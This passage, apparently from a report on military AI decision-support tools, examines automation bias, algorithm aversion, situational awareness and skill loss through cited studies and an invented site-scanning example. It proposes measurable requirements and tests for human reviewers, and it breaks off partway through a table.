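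The invented site-scanning tool shows why these errors need different remedies. Suppose it catches 90 of the 100 sites with new equipment and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, or 495. The imagery analyst then gets 585 flags a week, of which 90, or about 15 per cent, are true. The tool may still be good, since most flags are false only because new equipment is rare.

The remaining 9,415 sites get no flag, and only ten of them have new equipment. An analyst who trusts every flag will soon find out that some are wrong. If she assumes that unflagged sites have no new equipment, she will be right 99.9 per cent of the time, and months may pass before anyone tells her about a launcher she missed.

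### What makes people lean on a tool

People stop checking a tool partly because it has a good record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving a tool may therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

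Workload and repetition add to automation bias. If each flag takes two minutes, 585 flags take 19.5 hours, and an analyst who is behind has a strong incentive to let the tool decide. Military Times' *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, describes a medical machine that often stopped with unclear error messages. Operators pressed P to proceed dozens or hundreds of times a day. When a real fault occurred, one operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

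People who don't understand a subject usually write about it badly, which warns readers that the content may be wrong. Readers don't get that warning from a language model, which can write a clear, well-organised paragraph based on an invented fact.

A wrong answer from an AI tool can be hard to withdraw once it has reached senior people. An intelligence professional interviewed for Dorton's *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) said that their team needed a month or longer to work out a figure that an AI tool also estimated. By then, others had "latched on" to the AI's number, and the team had to ask them to tell their bosses that it was wrong. Whole organisations can also trust a faulty system too much. In the UK Post Office scandal, one of the cases in the 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues, officials trusted a non-AI accounting system despite substantial evidence of errors.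 The faulty system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran post office branches.

### An experiment in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how experience with AI affects reliance on it. The study surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by wing and tail shape, and practised five times. They then classified ten more aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each.

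In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. They also randomized whether the advice was right.

Reliance on AI first rose with people's knowledge and experience of AI, then fell. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The figure peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and dropped to 16 per cent for those with the most. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft. Those who had done well during practice changed their answers less often.

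The curve measures reliance, not error, because it counts switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. It also reveals little about individuals, because the statistical models explain at most about 2 per cent of the variation in switching. A unit therefore could not use a quiz about AI to choose its reviewers.

The participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently, but a later experiment suggests they might.

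### The same task at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or younger. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
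| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted for age, practice scores and other differences) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Average score in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as members of the public, which is encouraging, but the reason may be skill at telling the aircraft apart rather than anything to do with AI. Many members of the public had practice scores close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores reduces this concern, though five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

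The surveys were also three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in between. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't show that military training caused the difference. Cadets are students, and officers with twenty years' service might behave differently.

Neither experiment tested errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. The advice was also a simple identification, so the results may not apply to a language model that supports its answer with a persuasive written argument. The READIT experiment described earlier did involve working intelligence analysts, but it didn't test whether their trust matched the tool's performance.

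### Rejecting output that is right

Researchers call the opposite failure "algorithm aversion". Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice.

This figure probably exaggerates the problem. The advice was right in only about half the rounds, so 45 per cent of all rounds would mean people rejected roughly nine-tenths of the correct advice. The study counted advice as followed only when somebody switched to it, so the total seems to include people whose first answer was already right.

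In 1988, the US warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The West Point study says the crew rejected the system's output, while the 2024 case studies say the crew did not seem to recognise it. Better training in when to trust the system might have helped if the crew rejected the output, but if they did not recognise it, they needed a clearer display.

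Accepting an AI tool's mistake can lead people to reject correct output later. In Dorton and Harper's *Trustable AI*, a junior sailor on an aircraft carrier relied on an AI tool's classification to report a dangerous aerial threat. The sailor didn't know that the tool always chose the most dangerous label it couldn't rule out. The officer in charge realised that the threat could not be there, but lost trust in the sailor's whole section. The section needed nearly half the deployment to regain that trust.

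A reviewer of the site-scanning tool could develop a similar habit. If she rejected every flag, she would be right about 495 of the 585, or 85 per cent, but would dismiss all 90 true ones. A test should therefore keep separate counts of the true flags that reviewers reject and the false flags that they accept.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shows how an organisation can teach its people to over-rely on a machine. In semi-automatic mode, a person must approve a target before the system fires, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it.

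John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, gives a first-hand account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Early studies he worked on suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. But the Army came to trust automatic mode after crews used it against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Hawley urged caution in 1992, without success.

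During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and killed three people. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a "second look" before the system fired again. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the crews to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F-18.

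The F-18 shootdown is a weak example of automation bias, since the director never intended to fire. It better shows how a safeguard can fail when the people using it don't know, or forget under pressure, what the system will do next. The 2024 case studies by Kahn and colleagues include a clearer example. In some of the 2003 Patriot incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved a target that the system had misidentified. Army guidance had made automatic mode the default, and critics said that training relied on rote drills when crews needed practice in judgement.

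Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on the gap between the Army's users and the software contractors, and argues that a better organisational culture could not have prevented the computer malfunction. This explanation supports involving crews in development, whereas Hawley's supports better training. A buyer can require both without deciding which cause mattered more.

### What a person in the loop adds

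Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Patriot's manufacturer described the system as having automated operations with "man-in-the-loop (human) override". Palantir's assurance that people approve Maven's targets also relies on human oversight as a safeguard. But an inattentive person provides only what a source quoted by Breaking Defense called "the illusion of human judgment".

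People also make serious mistakes when no machine is involved. According to CNA (2018), a US research organisation, about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. A person in the loop can still help, as the officer on the aircraft carrier showed, but how much depends on how well that person checks.

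For the site-scanning tool, a simple calculation shows the difference. Assume that reviewers pass every true flag:

| | Careful reviewers | Reviewers who lean on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| False flags they reject | 90% of 495 | 70% of 495 |
| False flags that get through | About 50 | About 149 |
| True flags that get through | 90 | 90 |
| Share of passed flags that are true | About 65% | About 38% |

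In both cases, a person has approved every flag that reaches the all-source analyst, and the paperwork looks the same. It is optimistic to assume that careful reviewers keep every true flag. If they reject a tenth of them, the share of approved flags that are true falls only slightly, to about 62 per cent, but nine sites are lost in review on top of the ten that the tool missed.

"A person shall approve every flag" is easy to test, but it doesn't show whether the approval is worth anything. A better requirement covers the reviewers and the tool together:

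- Requirement: at least 60 per cent of the flags that reviewers pass shall be true, and reviewers shall reject no more than 5 per cent of the true flags they receive.
- Test: reviewers work through a full week of flags from 10,000 sites whose true state the testers know. They have the usual number of staff, the usual deadlines and their other duties.

### What the countermeasures cost

A general warning to stay alert is easy to add but probably not very effective. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts for drivers who relied too much on its driver-assistance software. Drivers could easily ignore the instructions that came with the update, and US regulators opened a new investigation four months later.

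Stronger measures take time away from other work. Using invented figures for the site-scanning tool, the table shows how much time these measures would add to the 19.5 hours that reviewers already spend on flags each week.

| Countermeasure | Extra work | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Show how often similar scores proved right | Five seconds for each flag | 0.8 hours a week |
| Explain each flag | 20 seconds for each flag | 3.3 hours a week |
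| Record one's own judgement first | 15 seconds for each site, plus 65 unflagged sites to review | 4.9 hours a week |
| Plant errors | 20 planted cases | 0.7 hours a week |
| Add a second reviewer | About 175 flags to review again | 5.8 hours a week |
| Train and test reviewers | 100 practice sites | 3.3 hours per reviewer, repeated when the model changes |

The evidence for these measures is uneven. CSET notes that much of the research on trust between people and machines concerns older automated systems, and notably less of it concerns AI.

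### Confidence displays and explanations

Telling people how well tested a tool is can change how they respond to its advice. The West Point cadets switched their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to their counterparts among the public. In Horowitz and Kahn's full sample, it had a much larger effect on people who already trusted AI.

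But the experimenters had set the accuracy at random, so the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets were responding sensibly to a label that had no relation to accuracy. A display is therefore only as useful as the record it is based on, and even an accurate display may not improve decisions. In the Facewise experiment, officers who saw a confidence percentage were not significantly more accurate than those who didn't.

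- Requirement: beside each score, the tool shall show how many checked sites with similar scores had new equipment, such as "20 of 50". The display shall help reviewers reject more false flags without rejecting more true ones.
- Test: 20 analysts each review 100 flags with the display and 100 without it. With the display, they must reject a share of the false flags that is at least five percentage points higher. The share of true flags they reject may rise by no more than two points.

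Explanations carry a similar risk. Research cited in the West Point study suggests that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. It found that the most effective designs make users question the output and verify it independently. Understanding a tool did help one signals analyst in the nine naval stories that Dorton and Harper collected. The analyst used it to find things worth checking but not to identify them. All five people in the stories who lost trust in a tool had trouble understanding what it was doing.

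The site-scanning tool's message "vehicle shape detected" gives the analyst nothing to check, even though it sounds like a reason. If the tool shows her the object in both images, she can look for herself.

- Requirement: for every flag, the tool shall outline the object that raised the score, show the same spot in the earlier image and suggest one detail to check.
- Test: two comparable groups of analysts review 60 false flags, including farm machinery that resembles launchers. Only one group sees the explanations, and it must reject at least as many of the flags as the other.

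### Recording one's own judgement first

An analyst who writes down her answer before she sees the tool's can compare the two. The Facewise study used this order to improve accuracy, and both aircraft experiments used it too. But the aircraft experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much answering first helped. Answering first didn't stop everyone from following wrong advice.

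The site-scanning tool makes it hard for an analyst to judge a site before learning the tool's answer. If her queue contains only flagged sites, she knows the answer as soon as she opens one, even if the score is hidden. The queue therefore needs some unflagged sites, which also show her what normal sites look like.

About one in 940 unflagged sites is a missed one, so adding 65 unflagged sites at random each week would turn up a missed site only about once every 14 weeks. The tool should instead choose unflagged sites that scored just below the threshold or that matter most to the commander, such as those near the river crossing.

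- Requirement: the tool shall hide its score and explanation until the analyst has recorded "new equipment", "nothing new" or "can't tell". One site in ten in her queue shall be unflagged, and nothing on the screen shall reveal which.
- Test: two comparable groups review the same 300 sites, and only one has to answer before seeing the tool's output. That group must accept fewer false flags without rejecting more true ones. Testers also ask its members to guess which sites were unflagged, and they must do no better than chance.

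Analysts in a hurry may click "can't tell" every time, so the agency should also track how often each answer appears.

### Planted errors

Planted errors have known answers, so a unit can use them to measure how often people pass false flags, which it can't do in a normal week because nobody knows which of the passed flags are false. Airport security does this by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. The aircraft experiments also used deliberately wrong advice, and the West Point version took cadets a median of 12 minutes, so a unit could run something similar often.

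It is less certain that planted errors make people more careful. People were found to check less when automation was always accurate, so planted errors might help by making a tool's record look less perfect. But they could also teach reviewers to distrust correct flags. Neither aircraft experiment tested whether wrong advice in one round changed how people treated later advice.

- Requirement: each week, the system shall add ten false flags with high scores and ten unflagged sites with real equipment, all from past cases. It shall give the reviewer the correct answer as soon as she has recorded hers and then remove the case.
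- Test: over ten weeks, reviewers must reject at least 90 of the 100 false flags and find the equipment at 80 of the 100 unflagged sites. They must not reject more of the true flags than before the trial. No planted case may reach the all-source analyst.

The last condition matters most, because a planted launcher on the commander's map would be an error the agency itself had introduced. Reviewers should also be told that the system plants cases, because they may stop trusting the people who run it if they find out by accident.

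### A second reviewer

A second reviewer is valuable only if she judges independently. Suppose careful reviewers have passed 90 true flags and about 50 false ones, and a second analyst passes all the true ones. If she also rejects 90 per cent of the false flags, about five remain, and 95 per cent of what passes is true. If she assumes that her colleague has already checked and rejects only 30 per cent, about 35 remain, and 72 per cent of what passes is true.

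The evidence comes mostly from individual cases. The officer on the aircraft carrier caught the sailor's mistake by drawing on knowledge of the ship's location and other intelligence on the threat. The second look in the Patriot batteries failed because it added a step to the firing process without giving anyone new information. Second opinions can also be wrong. One participant in Dorton's study recalled that outside analysts had dismissed an AI result that later proved accurate.

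The second analyst should therefore not see the score or her colleague's answer. She could guess the answer if she received only flags that her colleague passed, so her queue should also include some rejected ones. The 175 flags in the cost table include about 140 that were passed and 35 that were rejected.

- Requirement: a second analyst shall review every flag that the first one passes and a sample of those that the first one rejects, without seeing the tool's score or the first answer. If the two disagree, the report shall include both views.
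- Test: testers add 50 false flags and 50 true ones to the second analyst's queue. She must reject at least 45 of the false flags and pass at least 47 of the true ones.

An agency that can't do this for every flag has to decide where a mistake would do the most harm. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, argues that badly calibrated trust is riskier in decision support than in data analysis. For the site-scanning tool, this suggests starting with flags that are about to reach the commander's map.

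### Training and qualification

The West Point results are consistent with the idea that training helps, but they don't show which part of the cadets' education made the difference, if any did. The nine-country survey gives a reason for caution, because people with a little AI background relied on AI more than those with almost none. Nobody in the survey was assigned to take a short course, so it doesn't show that one would have the same effect. Still, an hour's introduction to what AI can do seems a poor substitute for practice with the tool's actual mistakes.

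Reviewers' own opinions are also a poor guide to whether training has worked. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a study of software developers by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI. Developers using the AI tools of the time took 19 per cent longer to finish their tasks but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The study measured speed in a different kind of work, but it is a good reason to test reviewers instead of asking them how well they did.

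Hawley faulted the Army for failing to prepare Patriot crews to supervise an automated system, which is a different job from operating it by hand. Supervising the site-scanning tool includes knowing that most of its flags are false, that it tends to confuse farm machinery with launchers, and that a site it doesn't flag may still have equipment.

- Requirement: before using the tool, and again after every change of model, each reviewer shall pass a test that includes the tool's known types of error.
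- Test: the reviewer judges 100 sites that she has never seen: 40 with false flags, 40 with true flags and 20 with equipment that the tool missed. She must reject at least 36 of the false flags, pass at least 38 of the true ones and find the equipment at 16 of the unflagged sites.

A reviewer who passes the qualification test may still check less carefully after six quiet months, so a unit can't rely on the test alone. The weekly planted cases would show whether her performance is declining.

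## Keeping people aware of the situation

A reviewer who catches every planted error may still have little idea what is happening along the river, because she judges one site at a time. Situational awareness depends on understanding how the sites relate to each other and what the enemy could do next.

A tool can greatly improve that awareness. At two minutes a site, looking at all 10,000 sites by hand would take about 333 hours a week, the work of more than eight full-time analysts. The hypothetical site-scanning tool cuts that to 19.5 hours and still finds 90 of the 100 sites with new equipment. But people who watch a tool's output may stop paying attention to the situation itself.

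### How awareness slips at each level

At the first level, perception, the tool filters what the analyst sees. The unflagged sites include ten with equipment that the tool missed, and they may also show things it wasn't built to find, such as fresh gravel on the tracks that lead down to the river. An analyst browsing the images might have taken the gravel as a sign of a planned crossing.

At the second level, people can adopt an understanding without working it out themselves. If a map is labeled "launchers cover the crossing", a staff officer can repeat this to the commander without knowing the launchers' range. If two launchers then move, an officer who worked out the ranges herself can tell whether the crossing is still covered, while one who only read the label has to wait for an update.

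The third level of situation awareness, projection, suffers when people make no forecast of their own. An officer who expects bridging equipment by hour 30 will wonder what is wrong if none has appeared by hour 32, but without a forecast she would have no reason to be surprised.

People also miss information that is in plain view. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews a study of 143 incidents from a US aviation safety reporting system between 1986 and 1992. The main awareness error was a failure to monitor, and the most frequent reason was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less frequent reason. This matters for planning tools because a staff that uses the time they save to take on more tasks also gains more distractions.

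### Experiments on people outside the loop

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends choices by applying stored rules. They varied how much control people kept and then made the system fail. People who had kept more control lost less awareness of the situation, and people with low awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness to a shift from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

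Later experiments had less consistent results. The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. For each measure, it calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if the measure rose with every increase in automation, −1 if it always fell, and near 0 if there was no consistent trend.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
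|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped people during routine work but hurt them when something failed. It reduced awareness in five experiments, showed no effect in four and increased awareness in two, so the average obscures large differences between experiments. One of the two that found an increase was Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), in which 30 people did a dynamic control task. Even in that experiment, people recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the task for them.

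The meta-analysis also found that the harm was greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Among six experiments that made this change, the correlation for performance after a failure was −0.90. By this measure, the invented planning tool is more dangerous than the site-scanning tool. But the individual results suggest that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. The measure of awareness also included mistakes such as accepting wrong advice, so it partly overlaps with automation bias.

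Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they consider essentially unpredictable. They would rather derive design principles from what researchers observe in those workplaces. Their objection is a good reason for a buyer to test the tool with its own staff, though it doesn't make the experiments useless.

One experiment with a military task supports leaving people a real decision. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, full automation and partial automation, in which the computer found and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. People responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation, and both led to fewer tracking errors than manual control.

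In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley describes an "automation conundrum": as automation becomes more capable and reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less able to take over. If she is right, a unit should practise handling the tool's failures more as they become rarer, though spending on that training is hard to justify.

### Showing the plan, the reasoning and the expected outcome

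Designers have tried to restore awareness by showing people more of what a software agent is doing. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed groups of uncrewed vehicles. For every mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second-choice plan. The simplest display showed the plans, a fuller one added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest also showed the outcomes the agent expected and how uncertain they were.

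Outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the agent's first choice wrong in three of the eight missions. Participants chose better with the fuller displays, with no increase in workload or response time. This is encouraging, but a staff facing a deceptive enemy may not have the information it needs to catch the agent's mistakes, as the participants did.

A language model's predictions are easier to check than its stated reasoning. If a planning tool predicts that the reserve will arrive at hour 32 and that the road will stay open until then, officers can compare both predictions with later reports.

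### Evidence from current systems and the loss of skill

All the experiments above predate the language models now in use, as do the studies behind the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review for the US Air Force. The review reports 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance, but it lists people's awareness of AI systems as a research gap and suggests studying imagery analysis and course-of-action tools separately. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, most of them conducted in laboratories.

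Newer research is only indirectly relevant. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and found a moderate link between awareness and performance. A staff can therefore score well on awareness and still decide badly, so a test has to measure both awareness and decision quality. Drivers have long supervised automation in cars, but *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on workload and glances away from the road as mixed.

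The most relevant recent evidence on skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to mark possible growths on video. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of cases before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Like imagery analysts, these doctors search pictures for something rare. However, the study did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

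Language models may also keep people from acquiring a skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, some of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for the others. The quiz followed a single short session, so it doesn't measure effects over a career. The result is still a reason for an agency to worry about its newest analysts as well as its experts.

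### Measuring what people know

The best-tested method is to freeze a simulation. At a moment that nobody expects, the screens go blank and everyone answers questions about the situation, which the testers compare with the true state of the simulation. This is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Suppose testers freeze a river exercise at hour 20, when cloud has hidden two nearby sites from the site-scanning tool:

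| Level | Question | Truth | Officer's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive | How many sites have launchers? | Six | Six | 1 |
| Perceive | Which nearby sites could the tool not check? | The rail yard and the quarry | None | 0 |
| Understand | What do the launchers cover? | The river crossing | The river crossing | 1 |
| Understand | Is there bridging equipment nearby? | Not known | No | 0 |
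| Foresee | When could the enemy first cross? | Hour 36 | Hour 48 | 0 |
| Foresee | If the reserve leaves at hour 26, will it be in time? | No, it arrives at hour 38 | Yes | 0 |

The officer scores two out of six, but he might easily rate his own understanding of the situation at six out of seven, because the map was clear and nothing on it worried him.

A single freeze provides little data, so suppose ten officers face three freezes each with the planning tool and three without it, answering a total of 60 questions at each level in each condition. Without the tool, they get 40 right on perception, 38 on understanding and 33 on foresight, for a total of 111. With the tool, they get 54, 36 and 24, for a total of 114. The officers became much worse at foreseeing what comes next, but a buyer who looked only at the totals would conclude that the tool had slightly improved awareness. The scores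 for each level should therefore stay separate.

Testers can't freeze a real operation, but they can use real-time probes, asking questions while the work continues, often by radio or telephone, and recording both the answer and how long it took. A quick answer suggests that the officer knew it or knew where to look. However, a question about unchecked sites may prompt her to look at them. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, tried brain measurements to avoid interrupting people, with 24 participants for one technique and 29 for another. A headquarters is unlikely to adopt such measurements soon.

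Self-ratings are easy to collect but the easiest to misread. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies, reports that most comparisons found no significant link between a popular self-rating scale and people's answers to probes. Self-ratings seem to reflect workload and confidence instead. People who happen to succeed also tend to rate their awareness higher, even when it was poor. An officer who doesn't know that two sites are missing from his map can't account for them when he rates his awareness.

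The review recommends SAGAT as current best practice and finds it more sensitive than real-time probes. But all the evidence it cites for SAGAT's validity comes from reviews by Endsley, who developed the method, so independent confirmation would be welcome.

### Requirements for staying aware

As in the earlier tests, the limits in the following tests are invented. The first requirement concerns what the filter leaves out. The site-scanning tool must already show analysts which sites it could not check, and the commander's staff needs the same information where it affects a decision.

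- Requirement: the map shall mark every unchecked site near a place that the commander has to decide about. It shall also show how many flags reviewers rejected there.
- Test: testers freeze 20 exercises. In at least 18, the officer on duty must name all the unchecked sites near the crossing from memory.

People are bad at noticing changes, even in a scene they are watching. In one experiment, viewers who were counting basketball passes often failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. An officer returning from a break has a harder task, because when a launcher is no longer on the map, nothing shows that it was there before.

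- Requirement: when a user returns, the tool shall list what has appeared, moved, disappeared or become outdated since that person last looked. Changes that affect a pending decision shall come first, and each mark shall stay until the user clears it.
- Test: 20 officers leave an exercise for an hour, during which ten things change and three of them affect the decision. Within two minutes of returning, at least 18 officers must be able to name all three.

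Users also need access to the raw material, including the part that the tool considered uninteresting. Otherwise nobody will find the gravel.

- Requirement: from any symbol on the map, a user shall be able to open the original image or report within ten seconds. She shall also be able to browse the latest images of unflagged sites in any area.
- Test: users open the sources of 50 symbols and the images of 50 unflagged sites, and at least 98 of the 100 must open in time. Testers also hide ten signs of activity that the tool can't detect, such as roadworks, among 100 unflagged images. Analysts who browse those images must find at least six.

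Making some judgements themselves keeps users involved. Analysts do this for single sites under the rule that they record their own answer first. For a staff, making a forecast is probably more useful, because it draws on the level of awareness that was worst affected in the example above.

- Requirement: at the start of each shift, before seeing the tool's options, the staff shall write down when the enemy could cross and what they would expect to see beforehand. The tool shall alert them when a new report contradicts the forecast.
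- Test: over 30 freezes, the staff's score on questions about the future may be no more than five percentage points lower with the tool than without it.

Officers could learn to avoid triggering the alert by writing vague forecasts that no report can contradict, so a supervisor should read a few forecasts each month.

### Taking over when the tool fails

Someone has to notice that a handover is needed before it can begin. In an experiment Gawron describes, a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing. This is why earlier requirements make the planning tool report lost or outdated data within a minute.

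People who notice a problem still need time to get ready to act. In one driving simulator, people could take back control within a couple of seconds, but those given five seconds' warning braked more and had less time to check their blind spots than those given seven. Similarly, a staff officer can open a paper map immediately but need an hour to understand what it shows.

The river example shows how a fast tool can leave no time for a handover. A staff that relies on the tool may wait until hour 22 to start planning so that it has better information, perhaps without realising that it has used up its safety margin. If the tool then fails, planning by hand will take six hours and end at hour 28, four hours after the commander had to decide.

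One remedy is for the tool to have a rough option ready while there is still time to act on it, even if it might have offered a better one later.

- Requirement: the staff shall have one workable option on paper by the last moment at which manual planning could have started. The tool shall save a readable copy of the map, the orders sent and the open questions every 15 minutes, on a device that works without it.
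- Test: testers switch the tool off without warning in 20 exercises. Within 30 minutes, the staff must answer five of six questions like those in the table above, and the commander must have a workable option by the deadline. Both conditions must hold in at least 18 exercises.

The National Academies point out that when AI performs a function too fast or handles too much data, people can't be expected to step in before an error happens. People can only switch the system off or change how it behaves afterwards, so a buyer shouldn't list "a person takes over" as a safeguard for such a function.

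### Practising without the tool

People can take over a task only if they still know how to do it. *Towards a human-centric taxonomy of automation types*, from an MIT research group that studies driving, lists continued practice of manual skills among what people need to recover from a failure. For imagery analysts, this means searching images that have no AI-generated flags.

A random sample would be a poor exercise, because only about one in 100 ordinary sites has new equipment. The practice set should include more of these sites, even though this makes it less realistic. The agency should also measure its analysts' skill before the tool arrives. Without that baseline, it can't tell whether analysts have lost skill or never had it.

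- Requirement: every three months, each analyst shall search 100 sites without the tool, 20 of which have new equipment. Each staff shall plan one operation without the planning tool in the same period.
- Test: an analyst may find no more than two fewer of the 20 than she did before the tool arrived. A newcomer with no baseline must find at least 16. The staff must produce a workable option within six hours.

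The search takes an analyst 3.3 hours each quarter. The planning exercise takes a whole staff most of a day, so a headquarters at war will want to postpone it. In a smaller version, two officers could plan by hand while the others use the tool, which would also give the commander a second opinion.

### Showing more without overloading people

Nearly every requirement above adds information to the screen. If 40 things change near the river each hour and each takes 30 seconds to read, reading them all takes an officer 20 minutes of every hour. If the six that affect the decision appear at the top, she can read only those in three minutes, but the choice of those six is another filter that can be wrong.

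The National Academies recommend fitting each display to one role, with filters that let a user briefly see what matters to someone in another. They also stress that a team is aware of the situation only if each member knows what their own job requires. If the commander needs to know about the cloud over the rail yard, it isn't enough for an analyst to know. For the river, an intelligence officer could read all 40 changes and add a seventh to the six the commander sees. The officer can also watch for deception, since an enemy who learns what the tool ranks highly could fill the top of the list with decoys.

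To decide how much to show, the developers can add one item to the screen at a time and repeat the freezes. Asking users what they want won't settle it, for the same reason that self-ratings mislead. If marking rejected flags on the commander's map doesn't improve the answers, or improves them but makes officers miss the bridging equipment, the marks belong on the analyst's screen.

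## Weighing the requirements against one another

Keeping rejected flags off the commander's map makes it easier to read, but the staff can no longer see how many flags the reviewers rejected. Many requirements for the two invented tools conflict in this way. If the buyer doesn't choose between them, the vendor or whoever is on shift when the conflict appears will make the choice.

### Where requirements collide

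The need for speed limits how much a staff can check. The staff at the river has to finish by hour 24, so an officer who spends longer testing the assumptions behind one option has less time for the others.

The threshold affects both how much equipment the tool detects and how many false alarms it raises. Lowering it makes the tool flag more sites with launchers, but also more sites with tractors. A better model or clearer images could increase detections and reduce false alarms, but once the tool is in use, its owner can only trade missed equipment against false alarms.

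The more detail a tool includes, the harder it is for a commander to notice what matters. If the tool keeps every caveat that analysts want, a commander who has to read 50 warnings may overlook the one about a four-day-old image.

A shared map keeps two sections of a headquarters from acting on different information. But if the map immediately shows the first analyst's assessment of a site, a second analyst can't judge the site independently, and any mistake in the first assessment spreads to everyone using the map. The tool can withhold the first assessment until both analysts have recorded theirs, but the map will be out of date until then.

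Wide access to data makes a tool more useful and a leak more damaging. At the cloud-covered rail yard, only an agent's report pointed to launchers. A tool that can't read such reports will miss what they contain, while one that can read them may expose the agent to anyone able to query it. Official policy pulls in both directions:

- Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, describes a memo that calls outdated classification procedures "endangering" to the department's mission.
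- MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since September 2026, that restricts what developers may enter into generative AI tools. Non-public information may go only into approved tools on the department's own systems.

When two requirements conflict, the one whose failures are easier to undo should generally give way. An agency can release an over-classified report later, but it can't take back an agent's name once an enemy has learned it.

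### From decisions to minimum levels

The choices are easier to make, and to defend afterwards, in this order:

1. List every decision that the tool's output feeds.
2. Rate how much harm a mistake could do in each decision, and whether anyone could undo it.
3. Trace each serious harm back to the functions that could cause it.
4. Set minimum levels for those functions that nobody may trade away.
5. Trade the remaining requirements against one another.
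6. Record who accepted the risk that is left.

For the site-scanning tool, the first two steps might produce this table:

| Decision | If a flag is false | If the tool misses a site | Can anyone undo the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
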